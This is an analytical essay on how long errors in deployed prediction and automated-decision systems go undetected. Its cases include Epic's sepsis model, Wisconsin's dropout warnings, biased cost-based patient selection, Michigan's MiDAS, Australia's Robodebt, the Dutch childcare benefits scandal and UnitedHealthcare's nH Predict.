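Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Patients who develop sepsis often do so within hours of arriving, so a hospital can usually learn within days whether a warning was right.

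The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues), appeared in June 2021, about three years after the release. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63 (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so some news coverage was wrong to describe the model as right 63% of the time.

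Liu and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Among 1,000 patients, 70 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 180 patients, including about 23 of those 70. Flagging 180 at random would catch about 13. About 157 of the model's alerts would be false alarms, which could lead staff to ignore the alerts. Andrew Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model had only minimal benefit over usual care.

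Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called those codes imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors have just ordered them. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

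The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. In published tests its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on either Epic's result or Michigan's.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital can adjust it using its own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones.

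The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts.

The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Alerts might also have prompted some of those orders and made the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

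### Checkable and checked

An output is checkable if someone could compare it to ground truth with reasonable effort, even if no one does. The sepsis model's outputs were checkable for years before anyone checked them.

Michigan's records contained about 60 sepsis cases a week, or about 250 a month. That is enough to estimate the share the model missed to within about six percentage points. With a month of records and a few days' wait, a hospital of that size could have found that the model missed most cases. The Michigan records ended in October 2019, and the results came out 20 months later.

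A fault therefore persists through four delays: the wait for ground truth, the time to collect enough cases, the time before anyone compares them with the outputs, and the time before anyone acts on the result. Feedback latency is only the first. For the sepsis model, the last delay was the longest at some hospitals. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of those still using the first version may have tested it and found that it worked well for their patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients.

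Checking a hospital's sepsis predictions takes more work than checking weather forecasts. Hospital staff have to agree on a definition of sepsis, link each score to what later happened to the patient, and remove alerts that came after a doctor had already acted. Weather agencies share observations and standard measures of error, and many run competing models on the same days. A hospital that has received a fact sheet reporting an AUC may also think that the vendor has already done the checking.

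The fault may have been noticed before it was published, because some hospitals may have tested the model privately and switched off its alerts. But if they did not share their findings, other hospitals would have benefited little.

### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. School counsellors mainly use the scores from eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, to decide whom to help first. The state produces those scores at the start of the year, almost five years before it can check whether the pupils graduated on time. Each new model therefore has to use data from much earlier pupils. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

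*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk did, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, a little below an earlier estimate of 0.86. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time but ranked them in roughly the right order.

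A school also wants to know whether the warnings help pupils, which is a separate question from whether the predictions are accurate, because help can change the outcome. The state labels pupils as high risk when their score, allowing for a margin of error, falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below and just above the cutoff are almost alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would show the effect of the label. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

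The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes this as a finding of no effect, which is too strong. The interval includes zero, but also an improvement that would be worthwhile for any school. The study was likely to detect an effect only if it was about ten points or more. The study also compared two labels within the system, so it can't show what would have happened if Wisconsin had never introduced the system.

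Accurate warnings might not help much, for several reasons. Schools differ in what they do for high-risk pupils, and educators told The Markup they had received little training in how the system makes its predictions. The warnings may also add little to what the state already knew. Perdomo and colleagues found that the state could identify pupils to help about as well from information about schools and districts alone as from individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, so if that finding is right, the state could direct money to them without scoring any pupils.

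Warnings may work better when combined with a definite plan. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The university changed both the advice and the predictions, so the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. It does show that an organisation can measure such a programme's effect on a late outcome if it plans to from the start.

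The Wisconsin study also found a racial disparity in the scores that the overall accuracy did not show. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A lower score means a higher priority, so a school working down the list would reach White pupils before non-White pupils with the same risk.

The first pupils with eighth-grade scores finished high school in 2018 and the study appeared in 2023, so about half of the delay was an unavoidable wait for outcomes. The state already knew the outcomes of the earlier pupils it used to train its models, so it could have tested the models separately on White and non-White pupils and might have found the fault before launch.

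### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and closer attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used commercial product that ranked patients by predicted medical costs and automatically identified the top 3% for a programme. The software didn't use race as an input.

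At that cutoff, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

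Checking predicted costs against actual costs every month wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the predictions were accurate. Making them more accurate would still have left sick patients with low costs at the bottom of the list. Guerdan and colleagues cite the study as a case of "label choice bias", in which the harm comes from choosing the wrong thing to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, that hospital staff had already recorded during ordinary care. This meant they didn't have to wait for new outcomes, but someone first had to doubt that costs were the right outcome to use. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of need, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap could have been larger.

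The company that made the software confirmed the result on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that having the software predict a combination of cost and health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### Delay, difficulty and who pays

| System | When ground truth arrives | Who made the comparison | When the main fault became public |
|---|---|---|---|
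| ECMWF's AI weather model | Hours to 15 days | The centre, its member states and outside researchers | Within about a year of launch |
| Zillow Offers | Months | The company | Within months of the worst purchases |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Hours to days | University researchers | About three years after release |
| Wisconsin's dropout warnings | Almost five years | University researchers and journalists | About 11 years after launch |
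| Cost-based patient selection | About a year for costs; measures of health already existed | University researchers | In 2019, from records for 2013–15 |

These systems give little support to the reliability claim. Wisconsin's model predicted dropout almost five years ahead with an AUC of 0.80, while Epic's first model had an AUC of only 0.63 at Michigan for predicting sepsis, usually hours or days ahead. Dropout may be easier to predict, because it depends heavily on school and district conditions that change slowly. Kahneman and Klein considered this kind of regularity necessary for skill.

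One way to allow for difficulty is to compare each system with a simple alternative, as the hurricane center does. A high AUC alone can't show that a system improves on what people already know. For dropout, the alternative is information about schools and districts, and adding individual scores improves accuracy only slightly. For sepsis, the alternative is the staff's judgement. The second version of Epic's model kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, whereas the original had done much worse on this test.

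These cases fit the detection claim better, though not perfectly. The system with the slowest outcome also had the longest delay before anyone found a fault. But sepsis outcomes were known sooner than house prices, and Epic's fault still took much longer to become public than Zillow's.

Who bears the harm from errors explains this difference better than how high the stakes are. The stakes were high for the sepsis model too, since a missed case can kill someone. Zillow lost its own money and, as a public company, had to report the loss. ECMWF's member states use its forecasts and sit on the committee that reviews them. Patients and nurses bore much of the harm when the sepsis model failed, and pupils and patients bore it in the other two cases. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model would predict this pattern.

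Five systems are too few to separate these influences, and they aren't a random sample. A hospital model that nobody has tested can't appear in the table, so the real delays are probably longer than these cases suggest.

Hospitals that use the same sepsis model would provide a fairer comparison. They predict the same condition, learn the outcome equally soon and face similar consequences from mistakes, but only some test the model on their own patients. Researchers could help a random half of the hospitals test the model, then compare how long each half kept using a version that performed badly.

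## Public benefit systems whose errors surfaced through appeals and inquiries

When a benefits agency accuses someone of fraud or tells them to repay money, the person may pay, object or do nothing, and none of these responses shows whether the agency was right. A hospital, by contrast, records which of its patients developed sepsis even if it never tests its sepsis model. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands made tens or hundreds of thousands of unsupported accusations or repayment demands before the authorities acknowledged the problem.

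### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched claimants' records for signs of fraud. In many cases the software also decided that fraud had occurred, without staff reviewing the evidence. The only check was the claimant's reply to questions that the agency sent to their online account. Claimants who later sued over the system (*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*) said that it treated a missing answer as grounds for a fraud finding, even if they no longer used the account.

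One common error arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, while the agency paid benefits by the week. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $6,000 over all 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden wages while on benefits, even though everything on the claim was true.

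The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and in 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 of the cases the software had decided alone (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The review found that 93% of the software's determinations were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The result became public in December 2016, just over three years after the software's launch. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then called on the state to re-examine every fraud finding from the period (Michigan Public, 2016).

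The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 cases in which the software had identified the suspect but staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. Those cases made up about a third of all those it had finished reviewing.

Staff involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways. Staff still let through thousands of findings that the agency later reversed, which fits the experiments on automation bias. A reversal doesn't prove that the agency had paid the right amount, because someone can receive too much by mistake without committing fraud.

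The 93% figure is better evidence than most error rates for deployed systems because reviewers went through the automated cases instead of waiting for people to appeal. In 2022 the state agreed to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for $20 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015, a month before Michigan stopped its software from making fraud decisions, and it used the same shortcut. The Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with annual figures from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the department divided the annual income evenly across the year.

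Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights while she studies and claims benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, the department will conclude that it overpaid her by A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total, although she owes nothing. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in *The Conversation* by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, points out that averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

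The first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, according to the inquiry's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme eventually affected more than 440,000 people (The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*). The New Daily (2023) reports that 381,000 of them paid a total of over A$750 million, or about A$2,000 each.

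Recipients had to check the debts themselves. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no phone number. The department refused to review some debts unless people sent payslips or bank statements, which for the 2010–11 cases were at least four years old.

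Officials knew about the main fault before the scheme started. In January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned the Department of Human Services that averaging would require a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't disclose how the scheme would use averaging.

Appeals then exposed the fault again. The minister Bill Shorten later told parliament that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of cases (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). In 2017 the tribunal found that debts of this kind weren't legally enforceable. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read that decision, according to The New Daily's *Official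 never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging, but it didn't appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have gone to a second tier of the tribunal and made the cases public. Accepting its losses in individual cases kept the rulings private and let the department apply the same method to everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or testing them in court.

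The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was another possible check that failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation. The commission also found that another senior official, Mark Withnell, had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

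The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than four years after the launch, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. None of these debts had a valid basis, because averaging couldn't establish who had been overpaid or by how much. Some of the people charged had probably received too much, so it would be misleading to call this a 100% error rate.

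In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts and A$112 million in earlier damages. The A$1.76 billion includes debts people never paid, although TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* says the scheme "recovered" that amount.

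### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used a statistical model to select childcare allowance applications for manual checks. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), says the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. The model scored the risk that an application was inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Inaccuracy is a poor proxy for fraud, because honest parents also make mistakes on complicated forms.

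The Dutch data protection regulator later found the model discriminatory because it used applicants' nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as others to be picked for checks (NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022)). The institute could make this comparison using only the tax office's records, without knowing whether any application was correct.

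Much of the harm came from what officials did after selecting a family. Under an "all or nothing" rule, one missing signature or unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family received €12,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share of the childcare bill. The tax office would demand all €12,000 back, although the family had already spent it on childcare.

In 2009 the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, advised that the tax office could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. He also considered the strict reading "arguable", and the tax office chose it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost, and their losses made the rule seem more secure.

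Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. They assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no data to support this figure. In the CAF 11 case, the tax office pursued the parents even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of "malice or gross negligence" and therefore refused them an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Officials hadn't recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence or hadn't told the parents the grounds. As in Australia, the accusations lacked support, but some of these parents may still have made mistakes.

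Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, attributes the wrongful treatment of an estimated 26,000 people to a policy based on the risk-detection algorithm. The parliamentary report gives human decisions a larger role. In its account, the model selected applications for checks, but officials and courts upheld the repayment rule, and officials decided whom to treat as malicious. However, the inquiry's remit excluded the risk profiles, so the report may understate the model's influence.

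The National Ombudsman exposed the CAF 11 case in August 2017, five months after an internal adviser had recommended compensation. Ministers treated it as an isolated incident for almost two years. Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the case in 2019, and a government advisory committee found institutional bias that November. By then the tax office had applied the strict rule for about ten years.

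By late December 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation. A much larger redress scheme followed. The newspaper NRC, relying on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, reports that the scheme paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If so, the finance ministry has paid at least €600 million to the wrong people, despite warnings from its officials.

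### Payment and silence as proof

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | Automated search for fraud; often averaged quarterly wages | Averaged annual income over fortnights | Model selected applications; officials applied an "all or nothing" rule |
| Volume | Over 20,000 fully automated findings and about 28,000 with some staff involvement | Over 440,000 people | 25,000–35,000 people judged malicious or grossly negligent |
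| Intended check | Claimant's answers to online questions | Recipient's payslips and bank statements | Parents' documents, then objections and courts |
| Decisions that failed review | 93% of automated findings; 47.5% of the others reviewed by May 2017 | All debts based on averaging, for legal reasons | 94% of those judgements, in a random check |
| Launch to official recognition | October 2013 to December 2016 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Strict rule from 2009; recognition in 2019 |
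| How the errors came out | Legal challenges and a state review | Tribunal rulings, a court case and a royal commission | Ombudsman, journalists, parliament and an advisory committee |
| Redress | Reversed findings; $20 million settlement | About A$2.4 billion, partly subject to court approval | Compensation, allegedly including 20,000 people who weren't victims |

In all three places, people who had done nothing wrong could leave the same records as people who had. Someone who doesn't reply to a letter may be hiding something or may have moved house. Someone else may pay a false debt because she can't find an old payslip, doesn't understand the letter or is afraid of debt collectors. The agency sees the payment and has no reason to reopen the case.

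The delay also made the accused person's evidence harder to find. Until 2011, the Dutch tax office sometimes checked claims as late as five years after awarding the allowance. A parent who could have produced a receipt at the time might no longer have it, and the tax office could demand several years' allowance back over a single missing document. A lender eventually learns whether a loan is repaid, but here some of the evidence needed to judge a claim was lost during the wait, and the burden of proof fell on the parent, who was least able to recover it.

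Financial targets could make wrong decisions look like successes. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped this sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. A wrongly withdrawn allowance would count towards this target if the office recorded it as an incorrect award. False debts could likewise count towards Robodebt's expected savings, since they brought in as much money as genuine ones. In simulations by Chien and colleagues, the systems that wrongly excluded people also scored higher when measured against their own records.

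Missing ground truth can't explain the whole delay. Employers had payroll records showing when people worked, so the Australian department could have compared a random sample of proposed debts with actual fortnightly earnings. Even at half a day each, 400 checks would have taken one person less than a year and measured the error rate to within about five percentage points. In Michigan, anyone who read ten of the reversed cases would probably have found averaged wages in about seven.

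Some of the faults could be found with even less work. Before the first decision, lawyers could determine whether the law allowed averaging, or allowed the tax office to reclaim a whole year's allowance for a small error. Lawyers answered this question in Australia in 2015 and, less firmly, in the Netherlands in 2009. These cases therefore support the detection claim only in part. Officials could believe that the systems worked because outcomes didn't come back to them, but several officials also had evidence to the contrary and didn't act on it.

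### What a successful appeal can show

Even a few appeals can reveal a fault in the rules. If a tribunal correctly holds that averaging can't establish a debt, its reasoning applies to every debt based on averaging. This works only if the agency has to take notice of the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

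Appeals are much worse at measuring how often a system is wrong, as a lawsuit over American health insurance shows. Many older Americans get their government-funded health cover through private Medicare Advantage plans, of which UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller. An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealthcare used the algorithm to cut off care too early, told employees not to deviate from its predictions, and knew of a 90% error rate (Pennic, 2023).

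No court has decided whether these allegations are true. UnitedHealth describes the tool as only "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal judge reversed, not a measured error rate, and that no public statistics exist on the model's accuracy.

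Suppose an insurer cuts off care for 1,000 patients. Ten appeal and nine win. If those ten rulings are correct, at least nine of the cut-offs were wrong and at least one was right. The error rate over all 1,000 could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%.

To narrow this range, we would need to know who appeals. Let e be the share of all cut-offs that are wrong, r the share of appeals that succeed, and k how many times as likely a wrongly cut-off patient is to appeal as a rightly cut-off one. If appeals always reach the right result, then

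r / (1 − r) = k × e / (1 − e)

When r is 90%, the left side is 9. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, k is 1 and the error rate is also 90%. If wrongly cut-off patients are nine times as likely to appeal, the error rate is 50%. It falls to 10% only if they are 81 times as likely to appeal. A 90% reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, because the error rate can be low only if patients are very good at judging whether they have a case.

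Wrongly cut-off patients might also appeal less often. The patients who most need care may be too ill or confused to challenge a decision, and some die before the dispute is settled. The plaintiffs include three estates, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If wrongly cut-off patients were a quarter as likely to appeal as the others, a 90% reversal rate would imply that 97% of all cut-offs were wrong.

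The formula also holds only if appeals reach the right result. An insurer may reverse a denial because a dispute costs more than a few days of care, or a patient may win with documents the insurer hadn't seen. Dutch courts, by contrast, accepted the tax office's rule for years, so parents' low success rate on appeal was not evidence that the decisions were fair.

A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict algorithm (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The increase is evidence that decisions changed, but it doesn't show which were wrong, because the insurer might previously have paid for care that patients didn't need.

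Comparing predicted with actual stays might not reveal the algorithm's errors. Managers set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to the health news site STAT, as reported by InsuranceNewsNet. If staff met that goal, the predictions would appear almost perfectly accurate because the insurer had ended care around the predicted day.

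In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about the tool, including documents on whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order doesn't decide the merits of the case. The documents may show what the company intended, but estimating the error rate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of cut-offs, including those nobody appealed.

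### Failures nobody investigated

Inquiries start because something has gone badly wrong, so we can't use their reports to estimate how often automated benefit systems fail. Suppose 100 agencies automate their fraud checks, 20 of the systems have serious faults, and three of those lead to an inquiry. Readers will learn about those three, but not about the 17 unexposed faulty systems or the 80 that worked. They could see the same three reports if only those three systems had been faulty.

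The reports also cannot identify what successful systems did differently. Another agency might have used the same kind of data matching without harm because its staff obtained payslips from employers before sending any letters. Or it might have demanded proof from recipients and still made few mistakes because most of them had steady earnings. Without such cases for comparison, a feature that all three failures share, such as placing the burden of proof on the accused, is a plausible but unproven cause.

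The missing failures probably differ from the known ones too. A person who receives a demand for thousands of dollars has a strong reason to complain, but someone an agency never tells about a benefit may not realise anything went wrong. Few people would appeal against a penalty that was too small or a payment they shouldn't have received, so in Michigan auditors later had to look for these errors in the agency's records. A state audit of its fraud investigations found that the agency had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million, partly because it hadn't programmed MiDAS correctly (Michigan Capitol Confidential). Another found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022 (Michigan Public, *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023).
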